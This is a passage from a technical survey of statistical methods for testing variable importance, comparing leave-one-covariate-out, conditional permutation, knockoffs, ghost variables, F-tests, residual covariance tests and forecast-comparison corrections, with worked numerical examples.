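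They compared conditional permutation with ordinary shuffling on simulated data with 300 cases and 100 inputs, using a neural network as the full model. The inputs formed ten blocks and were equally correlated within each block, and only five of them affected the outcome. At a significance level of 5%, ordinary shuffling produced too many false positives as the correlation increased from 0 to 0.8, while conditional permutation kept them at the intended rate. The two methods were almost equally good at ranking relevant variables above irrelevant ones, so the correction mattered mainly for deciding which variables to call significant.

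Watson and Wright had earlier used knockoffs for the same purpose. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a variable that has no connection with the outcome beyond what the real inputs explain. It must also be exchangeable with the original, meaning that swapping any set of variables with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the originals and copies unchanged. The model predicts each test case once with the real value and once with the knockoff, and a paired test compares the errors. This comparison has the same form as LOCO's, so Watson and Wright could use LOCO's statistical guarantees without refitting the model.

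The null hypothesis is that the model predicts no better with the real variable than with its knockoff. The size of the difference in performance is harder to interpret, because valid knockoffs can be more or less similar to the original variables. One standard construction gives an importance of 0.80 for X₁ in the running example, and others give less.

### What replaces the cost of refitting

Conditional methods avoid fitting a new model of the outcome, but they require the distribution of each variable given the others. Watson and Wright cite a proof that no efficient algorithm can generate useful knockoffs for every distribution, so any practical method has to make assumptions. Chamma and colleagues warn that small errors in the distribution of the knockoffs can lead to large errors in the results.

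Shuffling residuals gives correct draws only if the distribution of the residuals doesn't depend on the other inputs. Normally distributed inputs meet this condition, but many others do not. Borgonovo and colleagues took two inputs that ranged from 0 to 1 with a correlation of 0.95. Residuals have less room on one side near the ends of the range, so a residual from the middle can push a value there below 0 or above 1. Some of the altered cases did fall outside the range of the data.

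Their remedy is to convert each variable to a normal scale by its ranks, shuffle the residuals on that scale and convert the results back, which keeps the new values within the variable's original range. They also prove that the altered data have the correct distribution if the inputs depend on each other as they would in a multivariate normal distribution, whatever the variables' individual distributions.

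Reyero Lobo and colleagues defend the extra modelling in their paper on conditional importance, arguing that inputs are often related to each other more simply than to the outcome, for instance when they all come from the same measuring device. A quick linear method may then be enough to predict one input from the others, while predicting the outcome takes a large ensemble. Cases with no recorded outcome can also help fit the models that predict the inputs. The approach still needs one extra fit for every variable, so it reduces computation by fitting simpler models rather than fewer. The paper acknowledges that if both relationships are linear, the approach takes as much computation as LOCO.

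The paper's main theoretical result is that conditional importance is "doubly robust" for null variables. It goes to zero if either the full model's dependence on the variable goes to zero or the analyst learns to draw the variable correctly. In the example with a null X₁, if the analyst estimates the slope of X₁ on X₂ as 0.85 instead of 0.8, the replacement changes by 0.05X₂. The model multiplies X₁ by only 0.1, so its prediction changes by 0.005X₂. This change is the product of the two errors, so it is zero if either error is zero.

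For normally distributed inputs and a linear model, with the two regressions trained on separate samples, the average bias for a null variable is of order 1/n² when the variable is replaced and 1/n under LOCO, where n is the number of training cases. This result applies only to null variables. For a variable that matters, the analyst still has to halve the score, and an inaccurate full model can still distort it.

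### Ghost variables and curved effects

Ghost variables only require the analyst to predict a variable's average given the other inputs, whereas random draws require its whole distribution given those inputs. The average is enough to match refitting in linear models, but not when the variable has a curved effect.

Suppose that the outcome is

Y = X₁² + X₂ + noise,

with the same inputs as in the running example. The ghost variable is still 0.8X₂, so the best full model now predicts (0.8X₂)² + X₂ = 0.64X₂² + X₂. But the average of a square is larger than the square of the average, and the difference is the variance, here 0.36. The best prediction from X₂ alone is therefore 0.64X₂² + 0.36 + X₂. The ghost prediction is too low by 0.36 in every case. A refitted model would learn the missing constant from the outcomes.

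The population importance of X₁ is 1.18, and the ghost variable gives 1.18 + 0.36² = 1.31. The gap is larger when the other inputs contain less information about the variable. If X₁ and X₂ were independent, the ghost variable would be 0 for every case and give an importance of 3, compared with a population importance of 2.

The two agree if the full model is linear in the replaced variable, even if the slope depends on the other inputs, as in the product X₁X₂. Otherwise, if the full model is the best possible predictor, the ghost variable can only overstate the population importance, because its predictions use only the remaining inputs and so cannot beat the best reduced model. This need not hold for a fitted model. In the earlier example with a null X₁, the ghost variable removes the model's two mistakes entirely, giving a slightly negative importance of −0.0036.

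Yes-or-no variables cause a different problem. The ghost value of a holiday indicator might be 0.03, which is neither a holiday nor an ordinary day. A decision tree that splits the variable at 0.5 will treat it as an ordinary day, but a neural network may treat it differently because its training data contained no such value.

Random draws handle curved effects correctly. In the example with the square, a single draw gives an importance of 2.36, and halving it gives the population value of 1.18. Averaging the model's predictions over many draws also works, because the best full model's average prediction given the remaining inputs is the best reduced model. However, the analyst again needs the whole distribution of the variable and has to run the full model many times for every test case.

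### A test that only queries the model

Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn (2025), in *AICO*, use no auxiliary models. Their test replaces the variable with a baseline value, usually its average in the training data, and needs only the model's predictions. They reject shuffling because the random values add variance, and refitting because it takes too much computation.

For each test case, the method measures how much better the model predicts with the variable's real value than with the baseline. It tests the null hypothesis that the median improvement is zero or less by counting the cases where the prediction improves, as in the sign test that Lei and colleagues used for LOCO. In the running example, with 0 as the baseline for X₁, the real value gives a better prediction in about 65% of cases.

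The AICO test is exact at any sample size. With 100 cases and a median of zero, the probability that 59 or more cases improve is 4.4%, and the probability that 58 or more improve is 6.7%, so no cut-off alone gives a false-positive rate of exactly 5%. The test therefore always rejects when 59 or more improve, and rejects at random with probability 26% when exactly 58 do.

Giesecke and colleagues advise against baselines in regions with little training data, but when inputs are correlated, the average can easily be such a baseline. The test's exactness also applies only to the fitted model. In the example where X₁ is a null variable, the model 0.1X₁ + 0.92X₂ predicts slightly better with the real X₁ than with X₁ set to 0, because X₁ partly compensates for the error in X₂'s coefficient. With enough test cases, the test would correctly detect that this model benefits from X₁, although X₁ adds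 nothing to the best prediction.

For some purposes, the right question is whether a particular fitted model relies on a variable, and replacing the variable in that model tests this. Giesecke and colleagues applied this kind of test to large ensembles of boosted trees that predict credit-card default. Gender, marital status and age were significant even though the models also had the customers' payment history. US lending law protects all three, so a lender using such a model would need to know that its predictions depend on them, even if a refitted model could predict equally well without them.

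## The case for classical significance tests

Significance tests for nested regressions long predate LOCO. In linear regression, they answer both complaints against it, because a single fit provides the comparison for every variable and the test accounts for the larger model's extra input. Defenders of these tests also argue that holding out data for testing wastes evidence.

### What one regression already contains

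Suppose a least-squares model predicts an outcome y from a variable z and other inputs. Let b be the coefficient of z in this full model, e the model's residuals on the training data, and z̃ the residuals from regressing z on the other inputs.

Replace z in the full model with its prediction from the other inputs, z − z̃. This is the ghost variable again. Each prediction falls by bz̃, so the residuals become e + bz̃. Least squares makes e uncorrelated with all the inputs, and z̃ is uncorrelated with all the inputs except z, so e + bz̃ is uncorrelated with all the inputs except z too. Only the least-squares fit on those inputs has residuals with this property. The new predictions are therefore exactly those of the reduced model, and its residual sum of squares is

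Σ(eᵢ + bz̃ᵢ)² = Σeᵢ² + b² Σz̃ᵢ².

The cross term is zero because z̃ is a linear combination of the inputs, and e is uncorrelated with all of them. Dropping z therefore raises the residual sum of squares by the square of z's coefficient times the sum of squares of z̃, the part of z that the other inputs don't explain. This is the training-data version of the rule for population importance in linear models.

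The F-statistic divides this rise by the estimated noise variance s², which is the full model's residual sum of squares divided by n minus the number of coefficients. The standard error of b is s/√(Σz̃ᵢ²), so

F = b² Σz̃ᵢ² / s² = (b / standard error of b)² = t².

Linear regression software reports a t-statistic for every coefficient. Multiplying a variable's t² by s²/n, where s² is the full model's estimated residual variance and n is the number of observations, gives the rise in training mean squared error from dropping that variable and refitting. With 100 inputs, one fit therefore gives the increase in training error for all 100 leave-one-out refits.

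In the running example, the coefficient of X₁ is 1, the noise variance is 1, and the variance of X₁ that X₂ doesn't explain is 0.36. With 100 cases, the unexplained sum of squares of X₁ is about 36, so F is about 36 and t is about 6. Dividing F by n gives 0.36, the population importance in units of the noise variance.

The link also holds on test data. There the full and reduced models' predictions differ by b times the part of z that the other inputs fail to predict. The ghost variable leads to the same expression, except that the analyst can estimate the prediction of z from the test data instead of the training data. Take the average squared difference between the two sets of predictions and divide it by the full model's test error. For LOCO and for the ghost variable alike, the result is

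(F/n₁) × (1 + an error of order 1/√min(n₁, n₂)),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of training and test cases. The error arises because the two samples give slightly different estimates of the noise variance and of the unexplained variance of z. With 100 normally distributed cases in each sample, every such estimate is uncertain by about 14%, so the agreement is rough. With 10,000 it is close.

This version of LOCO measures how much the predictions change when the covariate is removed. The difference between the two test errors also includes twice the average product of the full model's residual and the change in prediction. This term is zero on the training data but not on the test data, so LOCO importance, unlike F, can be negative.

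In a linear model, permutation importance is about 2b² times the total variance of z, regardless of how much of that variance the other inputs explain. So it is proportional to F only if z is uncorrelated with the other inputs.

F grows with the number of cases, so a large F does not by itself mean that a variable is important. If the coefficient of X₁ were 0.05, its population importance would be 0.0009, less than a thousandth of the noise variance. With 10,000 cases, F would still be about 9 and t about 3, which most researchers would call significant.

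### How the test allows for the extra input

Adding an input to a least-squares regression can never raise the training error, because the procedure could always set the new coefficient to zero. Comparing training errors therefore favours the full model even if the extra input is pure noise.

The F-test corrects for this by comparing the improvement with what a useless input would produce. If z is a null variable and the noise is normal, the drop in the residual sum of squares equals the noise variance times the square of a standard normal variable. F then averages about 1 rather than 0. With 100 cases and two coefficients, a null variable has an F above 3.94 in 5% of samples, so this is the cut-off for a 5% test. The probability that a null variable reaches 36 is about 3 in 100 million. (AIC, Mallows's Cp and adjusted R² deal with the same advantage by penalizing the larger model.)

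The F-test is exact at any sample size if the linear model is right, the noise is normal with constant variance, and the analyst chose the inputs before seeing the data. It requires no held-out cases.

### The evidence lost by holding data out

Diebold (2015), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, criticizes how economists use the test he and Mariano published in 1995. The Diebold–Mariano test divides the average difference in loss between two forecasts by its standard error, much as LOCO does with its paired differences. It was meant for comparing forecasts, but most later researchers have used it to compare models, by fitting them to the early part of a data set and forecasting the rest. Diebold argues that models can be compared with simpler and more compelling tests that use the full sample.

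In the running example, with 50 of the 100 cases held out and models close to the best possible, LOCO importance is 0.36 with a standard error of 1.30/√50, or 0.18. The estimate is two standard errors from zero, while the t-statistic from the full sample is 6. Holding out half of the data explains only part of this gap, since 100 test cases would put the estimate only 2.8 standard errors from zero. The rest comes from how LOCO's uncertainty is measured.

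Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, analyze the losses of least-squares forecasts from a full and a reduced regression. The forecaster fits both regressions to the first part of the data, predicts the next observation with each, adds that observation to the training data and refits both, repeating until the data run out. The test statistic is the sum of the differences in squared error divided by the noise variance. This procedure is LOCO with a training set that grows by one observation at a time.

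They prove that in large samples this statistic equals

W(all the data) − W(the initial training data) + a constant,

where W is the Wald statistic, which for one variable is essentially F. If the forecaster of the running example starts with 50 of the 100 cases, the two values are about 36 and 18, and the constant is about −0.4. The elaborate forecasting exercise therefore amounts to computing F on all the data and then subtracting the evidence in the first half.

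The approximation is good in moderate-sized samples. In simulations with 200 observations, Hansen and Timmermann found correlations of 0.93 to 0.98 between the two sides of the equation, across six kinds of data and ten ways of splitting them. The loss of power depends on the split. Starting the forecasts after 75% of the data instead of 25% reduces power as much as throwing away 42% of the sample.

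In economics, a variable is often significant in the full sample but doesn't improve forecasts significantly. Many researchers conclude that the full-sample result was spurious, but Inoue and Kilian (2005) argue in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability* that neither data mining nor unmodelled structural change is a plausible explanation. The 2002 version of the paper shows that full-sample and forecasting tests are equally reliable when nothing is predictable, provided that each uses appropriate critical values. The forecasting test may lack the power to detect a variable that matters.

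### What the F-test takes for granted

The argument about power assumes that the regression is correctly specified. Suppose X₂ is standard normal, and X₁ and Y each equal X₂² plus its own independent noise with variance 1. X₁ is a null variable, because X₂ alone determines the best prediction of Y. But a linear regression cannot represent the curve in X₂, so X₁ serves as a substitute. With 100 cases, the F statistic for X₁ is about 80.

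A flexible algorithm would learn the curve from X₂, and refitting it without X₁ would hardly change its error. But this advantage comes from the algorithm rather than from LOCO, since LOCO with linear regression would give X₁ the same undeserved importance as the F-test does.

Noise whose variance changes from case to case is easier to handle. Hansen and Timmermann note that a robust variance estimate can easily adapt the full-sample Wald test to such noise, while the standard forecasting test does not account for it. But a robust variance estimate does not correct a regression with the wrong functional form.

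An earlier search among models also invalidates the F-test. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) measured this effect in their *Comment* on Diebold's article. They simulated 50 observations of an outcome that none of the available inputs could predict, fitted every regression with a fixed number of inputs, and checked whether the best one beat a model with no inputs at the usual 5% significance level. This happened in 5% of samples when there was a single candidate regression and in more than 70% when there were 25 available inputs. For regressions with one input, this is consistent with the 72% chance of at least one false positive in 25 independent tests at the 5% level.

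A search was much less likely to succeed when the coefficients were estimated on one sample and the errors measured on another. For regressions with four inputs, the pool had to contain 20 inputs, giving 4,845 possible regressions, before the best one had a 5% chance of winning by that margin. A useless input makes predictions on new data slightly worse on average, so chance has to more than offset that loss for the input to appear useful.

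Estimation error handicaps the larger model on held-out data. This protects against a search, but it is also one reason the forecasting test has low power. Hansen and Timmermann acknowledge that the argument for held-out data weakens if the analyst corrects the comparison for this error, as some forecasting tests for nested models do. Held-out data also does not protect against a search over the split. In linear regressions, trying many split points and reporting the most favourable one can more than quadruple a 5% false-positive rate.

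LOCO's split sample also provides an independent check, because the second half of the data is not used to select variables. In the simulation by Lei and colleagues, F-tests on the first half would tend to confirm the 12 irrelevant variables that the lasso had kept, because the lasso chose them for chance relationships in that half.

The F-test concerns a population coefficient, while a forecaster may want to know which model will predict better given its estimation error. Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, designed forecast comparisons for that purpose. In their theory, the models may be misspecified and estimation error does not vanish as the sample grows. Hansen and Timmermann accept this as a good reason to test on held-out data, even though doing so reduces power.

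### A covariance test for any algorithm

A random forest has no coefficients to test, but the residual covariance test, which Shah and Peters introduced in 2020 as the generalized covariance measure, extends the classical approach to any algorithm. The analyst fits one model that predicts the outcome from the other inputs and another that predicts the variable being tested from those same inputs. The average product of the two residuals across cases estimates their covariance. For a null variable the covariance is zero, and in large samples the estimate divided by its standard error is approximately standard normal.

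With least squares, this is almost the t-test. The outcome's residual after removing the other inputs is e + bz̃, so the average of its product with z̃ is b times the average of z̃². That average product is zero exactly when b is zero.

Zheng and Raskutti (2025) compare this test with LOCO in *Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency*. The two scores have different scales, so Zheng and Raskutti compare their relative variability, which is each score's standard deviation divided by its mean. A method with lower relative variability separates real effects from zero more clearly.

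For linear models, they prove that the residual covariance always has the lower relative variability, whatever the correlations among the inputs. The reason is visible in what one case contributes to each score. Let β be the variable's true coefficient, r the part of the variable that the other inputs do not explain, and ε the noise. With the best possible predictors, the contributions are

residual covariance: βr² + rε

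LOCO: β²r² + 2βrε.

Dividing each by its mean makes the first terms identical, but LOCO's second term still has twice as much noise. This is because LOCO essentially estimates the square of an effect, and a 10% error in the effect becomes an error of about 20% in its square.

If the inputs are normal, σ² is the noise variance and v is the variance of r, the squared ratio of the two relative variabilities is

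(4σ²/β² + 2v) / (σ²/β² + 2v).

In the running example, this ratio is 4.72/1.72, so LOCO needs about 2.7 times as many cases for the same relative precision. The ratio approaches 4 as the effect shrinks (it is 3.98 for a coefficient of 0.1) and 1 as the effect grows.

On the training data, the same 0.36 rise in error gives an F of 36 and a t of 6, so the theorem doesn't mean that the rise contains less information. The analyst loses precision by dividing a squared quantity by its own standard error, which for small effects gives a ratio of about half of t. The calculation also treats the best predictors as known, so it leaves out the errors of the fitted models.

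Zheng and Raskutti use the same approach for mean substitution, but compare only its variance with LOCO's. In the example, the variance per case is 6 for mean substitution and 1.7 for LOCO. However, mean substitution gives a larger score, 1 instead of 0.36, and by their own criterion it has the lower relative variability, 2.4 against 3.6. Lower relative variability does not show that a score measures the loss from removing a variable.

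### Curved effects and the blind spot

For additive models, in which each input has its own curve, the result depends on how closely the variable's effect follows a straight line. The correlation between the parts of the variable and its effect that the other inputs do not explain must be high enough. When noise dominates, the efficiency ratio is four times the square of this correlation, so the residual covariance test is more efficient if the correlation is above one half in absolute value. A cubic effect of an independent standard normal input easily meets this condition, and the efficiency ratio is about 4.2 when the noise variance is 1.

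The residual covariance test cannot detect symmetric effects. If Y = X² + noise and X is symmetric around zero, Y is high at both ends of X's range, so the positive products of residuals cancel the negative ones and the covariance is zero. The same happens to X₁ in the earlier example, Y = X₁² + X₂ + noise. Its population importance is 1.18, but its residual covariance is exactly zero, so more data would not help the test detect it. An F-test also misses it unless the analyst adds X₁² to the regression.

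An input's covariance with the outcome can also be zero when the input acts only through a product with another input. If Y = X₁X₂ + noise and the inputs are independent with mean zero, increasing X₁ raises the outcome when X₂ is positive and lowers it when X₂ is negative. These effects cancel in the covariance, but LOCO squares the changes in prediction, so they add up.

Zheng and Raskutti also extend the theorem to single-index models, in which a weighted sum of the inputs passes through one curve, as in a very small neural network. This extension is less convincing because the proof replaces the curve with a straight line, which it justifies by assuming that the weighted sum is large. When the sum is large, the slope of the S-shaped logistic curve is close to zero, and the neglected terms shrink no faster than the slope.

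### Simulations and real data

The main simulations had 1,000 cases and 20 inputs, eight of which affected the outcome. With boosted trees, the methods performed about equally well on a linear model. On an additive model, the residual covariance test found more of the relevant variables than LOCO, but it missed the two symmetric effects, a square and a cosine, as the theory predicts. It also took about twice as long because it needs two fits per variable. For 100 inputs, that means 200 fits, compared with 101 for LOCO.

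When an irrelevant input was correlated with a relevant one, the residual covariance test found the relevant input at every correlation up to 0.9, while LOCO was more sensitive to the correlation and made more false discoveries. LOCO also did worse when the inputs had many extreme values. With 500 inputs, 40 of them relevant, the residual covariance test was slightly better than LOCO on the linear model and about as good on the additive one. The lasso did best on the linear model.

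No method did well on a model with strong interactions. LOCO could in principle have detected X₁ and X₂, because the model included the term 3X₁X₂. If the inputs are independent, that term alone gives each variable a population importance of at least 9, compared with a noise variance of 0.01. The boosted trees used the default settings of the R package gbm, which allow one split per tree and so cannot represent interactions. A small neural network also did poorly. But LOCO with suitable boosted trees recovered most of the variables in Yasenov and Adams-Cohen's product formulas, so the failure is better explained by the fitted models than by refitting.

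Zheng and Raskutti also selected variables in four real data sets, keeping those that a method chose in at least four of five cross-validation folds. The table lists the mean squared prediction error with the variables selected by the residual covariance test, then with those selected by LOCO.

| Outcome and number of cases | Linear regression | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log price of Airbnb listings in Quebec City (1,863) | 0.334 / 0.337 | 0.251 / 0.296 | 0.289 / 0.323 |
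| Productivity of social media users (4,999) | 95.95 / 95.95 | 91.23 / 91.85 | 84.70 / 85.61 |
| Quality score of red wines (1,599) | 0.43 / 0.44 | 0.41 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.59 |
| House values in Boston (506) | 25.79 / 32.28 | 15.25 / 19.17 | 21.21 / 23.13 |

The residual covariance test was never worse, but in seven of the 12 comparisons the gap was smaller than either method's standard error. On the Airbnb data the test also tended to select more variables, which could lower the error by itself. The results support using the test to choose which variables to keep, at least when their effects are roughly monotone.

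Its score is less useful for measuring how much a variable matters. In the running example, the residual covariance equals the population importance, 0.36, only because the coefficient is 1. If the analyst recorded X₁ in units a tenth as large, its values would be ten times larger and the covariance would rise to 3.6. F, the population importance, and the best attainable error with and without X₁ would stay the same.

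## Is it fair to compare models with different numbers of inputs?

The F-test adjusts for the full model's extra input, whereas LOCO compares the two test errors without adjustment. On test data, the extra input puts the full model at a disadvantage, because it has one more coefficient to estimate from the same cases. People who call the comparison unfair usually suspect that the larger model has an advantage, which is true only on training data.

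### The handicap in least squares

For least squares with normally distributed inputs, the handicap has an exact formula. Suppose there are n training cases, k inputs and no intercept, and the noise has variance s². The estimated coefficients differ from the true ones, and the covariance matrix of these errors is s²(XᵀX)⁻¹, where X is the table of training inputs. For a new case with inputs x, the errors add s²xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x to the expected squared error. The average of this term over training samples and new cases is s²k/(n − k − 1), however strongly the inputs are correlated. The expected test error is therefore

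s² + s²k/(n − k − 1) = s²(n − 1)/(n − k − 1).

Dropping a null variable leaves the noise unchanged and reduces k by one, so the expected test error falls by

s²(n − 1)/((n − k)(n − k − 1)).

With 100 training cases and noise variance s², dropping a single null variable lowers the expected error by 0.012s² for a model with 10 inputs and 0.040s² for a model with 50. The reduction grows quickly as the number of inputs approaches the number of cases. With 90 inputs it is 1.1s², which is more than the noise variance.

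Adding a null tenth input lowers the average training error from 0.91s² to 0.90s² but raises the average test error from 1.100s² to 1.112s².

If the variable does add something, the reduced model has a handicap of its own. Write θ for the variable's population importance. Whatever the remaining inputs can't explain acts as extra noise in the reduced model, so its noise variance is s² + θ and its expected test error is (s² + θ)(n − 1)/(n − k). Subtracting the full model's error gives the average LOCO importance:

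(n − 1)/(n − k) × (θ − s²/(n − k − 1)).

The average is positive only if θ is greater than s²/(n − k − 1). Below this break-even point, including a variable makes predictions worse on average, even if it carries real information. In the running example, θ is 0.36 and s² is 1, so X₁ is worth including with six or more training cases. If its coefficient were 0.05 instead of 1, θ would be 0.0009 and the full model would need about 1,115 cases to predict better than the reduced one.

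The factor in front of the bracket is above 1 whenever the model has at least two inputs, so LOCO can also overstate a variable's importance. With 100 cases and 10 inputs, it understates population importance on average when θ is below 0.12s² and overstates it above that. It overstates the importance of a strong variable because removing that variable makes all the other coefficients harder to estimate.

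The fairness of the comparison depends on what the score is supposed to estimate. LOCO is biased by these amounts as an estimate of population importance, but it is unbiased as an estimate of the variable's importance to a procedure trained on n cases, because the error from estimating the extra coefficient is part of the effect of including the variable on the predictions.

### How strong the evidence has to be

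The classical criteria for choosing between nested regressions also weigh the improvement in fit against the extra coefficient. Each amounts to a threshold on t², the square of the variable's t-statistic.

| Rule | Keeps the variable if t² is above | How often a null variable passes |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted R² | 1 | 32% |
| Mallows's Cp and AIC | about 2 | 16% |
| Significance test at 5% | about 3.84 | 5% |

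Adjusted R² divides the residual sum of squares by n minus the number of coefficients, so it rises when an added variable has an F statistic above 1. Cp adds twice the estimated noise variance, s², for each coefficient, so a variable must lower the residual sum of squares by more than 2s² to stay in. For AIC, the threshold for the F statistic is (n − k)(e^(2/n) − 1), which is close to 2 when the model has few inputs. With 100 cases, it is 1.82 for 10 inputs but only 1.01 for 50, so AIC is too lenient in large models.

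A t² of 2 is a sensible threshold for prediction because it is about the average for a variable at the break-even point, where including the variable neither helps nor harms predictions. A null variable has an average t² of about 1. For a variable that matters, the average is higher by about θ(n − k)/s², which is about 1 at the break-even point. Selection by adjusted R² keeps a variable when its estimated population importance is above zero, while selection by Cp keeps it when the estimated gain exceeds the prediction error added by estimating its coefficient.

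With a coefficient of 0.05 in the running example, X₁ improves predictions on average once there are about 1,115 training cases, but a 5% test has less than an even chance of detecting it until there are about 4,300. An analyst who drops every variable that is not significant will therefore drop some that would have improved the predictions.

### How forecasting economists corrected the comparison

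Economists found the same problem when they tested whether an extra variable improves forecasts. The Diebold–Mariano test subtracts the larger model's average error from the smaller model's, divides the difference by its standard error, and compares the ratio with a standard normal distribution. But if the extra variable has no predictive value, the ratio isn't normally distributed, and it tends to be negative because the larger model has the higher expected error.

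McCracken (2007) derived the distribution of this ratio for nested models, and Clark and McCracken (2001) did the same for a related statistic. In the simplest settings, these distributions depend on the number of extra inputs, the number of forecasts per initial training case, and whether the forecaster trains on all past data or on a moving window. A researcher therefore needs special tables or a simulation to find the right cut-off.

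Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, proposed a simpler remedy, which is to correct the difference in error before testing it. For a test case with outcome y, let u = y − g(x) be the reduced model's error and v = y − f(x) the full model's. The corrected difference is

u² − [v² − (f(x) − g(x))²].

The term they subtract from the full model's squared error is the squared gap between the two predictions. For a null variable, this gap is pure estimation noise. It also equals u − v, because y cancels, so the corrected difference is

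u² − v² + (u − v)² = 2u² − 2uv = 2u(u − v).

This quantity is twice the reduced model's error, u, times the difference between the two models' errors. For a null variable, its average should be about zero, because u then consists mostly of new noise, which is unrelated to the difference between the two models' predictions. In least squares with constant noise variance, the average is exactly zero.

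To carry out the test, the analyst computes the corrected difference for every test case and divides the average by its standard error. A ratio above 1.282 counts as significant at the 10% level, and one above 1.645 at the 5% level. These cut-offs come from the normal distribution, but the ratio is only roughly normal. Clark and West justify them using tables of the correct distribution for 400 combinations of the number of extra inputs and the ratio of forecasts to training cases. When the forecaster trains on all past data, 1.282 is between the 90th and 95th percentiles in every combination. With a moving window, it is just below the 90th percentile in four of them. A nominal 10% test therefore gives between 5% and 10% false positives, or slightly more in those four cases. Clark and West acknowledge that they have no proof that the pattern holds in general.

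Their simulations imitated two common applications, predicting monthly stock returns from the dividend–price ratio and quarterly economic growth from an index of economic activity. In 48 settings with a null variable, a nominal 10% test should have found an improvement about 10% of the time. The median rate was 0.8% without the correction and 8.0% with it.

More forecasts made the uncorrected test worse, because they gave a more precise estimate of a negative difference. In one setting with 120 training months, 720 forecasts and a noise variance of 18, the uncorrected difference averaged −0.24 and the corrected one averaged 0.01. The handicap also makes the uncorrected test more likely to miss variables that matter. When the ratio did predict returns, lowering the best attainable error by about 5%, the uncorrected test detected it in 3% of samples with 360 forecasts, and the corrected test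 detected it in 19%.

The corrected difference is a good test statistic, but a poor importance score unless it is halved. The squared gap between the predictions is pure noise for a null variable, but for a variable that matters it also includes the variable's real contribution, which the correction then counts twice. In the running example with the best predictors, u − v is the part of X₁ that X₂ does not explain, and the corrected difference averages 0.72 instead of 0.36.

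Half of it, u(u − v), has an average equal to the population importance when both models are the best possible, whether the variable is null or useful. In linear regression, u(u − v) is the variable's estimated coefficient times the product that the residual covariance test averages, so it doesn't depend on the variable's units. Calculating it needs no further fits, because LOCO has already produced both predictions.

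### When the handicap belongs in the answer

Clark and West applied their test to data on economic growth. The reduced model predicted each quarter's growth from the previous quarter's, and the full model added four past values of an activity index published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. They made 80 forecasts for 1985 to 2004, training on a moving window of 67 quarters. The full model's mean squared error was 3.93, slightly higher than the reduced model's 3.89. But the test's correction was about a quarter of the full model's error, and the corrected difference was significant, at 2.07 times its standard error.

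So the index contained information about future growth, yet a forecaster who used it would have made slightly worse predictions than one who did not. Both results can hold because the corrected test assesses population importance, while the raw errors measure how well the two models predicted after training on 67 quarters.

The result for stock returns was weaker. With a ten-year moving window and 492 monthly forecasts, adding the dividend–price ratio raised the error from 18.92 to 19.57. The correction removed almost exactly this difference, leaving a ratio of 0.04. The handicap therefore accounts for the full model's larger error, but there is no sign that it masked any contribution from the dividend–price ratio.

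Giacomini and White adopt the forecaster's perspective. Their null hypothesis is that the two methods predict equally well at the training size actually used. For nested models, this differs from the hypothesis that the extra variable is null. In least squares with normal inputs, equal accuracy means that the variable's contribution exactly offsets the error from estimating its coefficient. On this view, subtracting the estimation penalty would remove information the forecaster needs.

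In the simulations, the full model predicted worse than the smaller one at those training sizes, so a test of whether it predicts better should find an improvement in less than 10% of samples. The uncorrected test found one in only 0.8%, which is consistent with this, although Clark and West write that it "performed abysmally" because the rate was so low.

The Giacomini–White approach also has the practical advantage that the ordinary test is valid even for nested models, because the average difference in error is approximately normal when the training window has a fixed length and the number of forecasts grows. The window has to stay fixed because the hypothesis concerns one training size. The theory also requires many more forecasts than training cases, which is consistent with Luo and Barber's result that learning about a procedure's average performance takes far more data than one training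 set.

Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, treat the two approaches as distinct, one based on West (1996) and the other on Giacomini and White. Economists who use the first do not deny that the larger model's handicap matters for forecasting. In *Clark-McCracken test*, an online discussion of the software for these tests, Clark explains that if the smaller model is the true one, it should be more accurate in finite samples, and "we should use that one for forecasting".

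Like the forecaster, a doctor deciding whether to keep measuring a biomarker has reason to count the full estimation penalty, as long as the hospital will train its model on about as many patients as the study did. If the hospital will have ten times as many, the penalty will be about a tenth as large, so the raw difference in the study understates how useful the biomarker will be. A biologist asking whether the biomarker carries any information about the disease that the other inputs lack has no reason to count the penalty.

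### Noise variables that improve predictions

An extra null variable can improve an ensemble of decision trees, as Mentch and Zhou (2020) show in *Getting Better from Worse*. LOCO can therefore overstate the importance of a null variable in these ensembles, although the least-squares formula might suggest that such a variable always makes a model worse.

Bagging trains many trees on random resamples of the data and averages their predictions. The researchers' variation, augmented bagging, first adds columns of random numbers to the inputs. In the main simulations, they used 100 training cases with five real inputs, each with a coefficient of 1, and added between 1 and 250 noise columns. They varied the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance of the true signal divided by the noise variance, from 0.01 to 2.07. For each setting they averaged the error on 1,000 test cases over 500 repetitions.

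At a ratio of 0.01, adding noise columns kept reducing the error. With about 25 noise columns, augmented bagging already predicted better than the best-tuned random forest trained on the five real inputs. At a ratio of 0.14, adding independent noise columns reduced the error only up to about 50 columns, after which it rose again. Noise columns correlated with a real input remained useful at higher ratios. These correlated columns are also null variables, because they add no information once the real inputs are known.

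Adding useless columns can improve the predictions of bagged trees because these trees overfit when the signal is weak. Trees that can also split on random numbers use the real inputs less often, which weakens the estimated effect of each real input when the trees are averaged. This is a form of shrinkage, like the penalty in ridge regression, which pulls the coefficients towards zero.

For linear models, Mentch and Zhou cite a theorem by Kobak and colleagues that makes the link exact. Add q noise columns N, each with variance λ/q, to the inputs X, and use the smallest coefficients that fit the training data perfectly. The coefficients of the real inputs are then

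Xᵀ(XXᵀ + NNᵀ)⁻¹y.

As q grows, NNᵀ approaches λ times the identity matrix, and the formula becomes ridge regression with penalty λ. Adding enough noise columns of the right scale therefore improves the predictions whenever some shrinkage would.

The effect also appeared in real data. Mentch and Zhou added increasing amounts of noise to the outcomes in 14 data sets. In 12 of them, augmented bagging with a tuned number of noise columns soon predicted better than ordinary bagging, and its advantage grew with the noise. The two exceptions had the most inputs, 468 and 1,142, and many of these may already have been useless.

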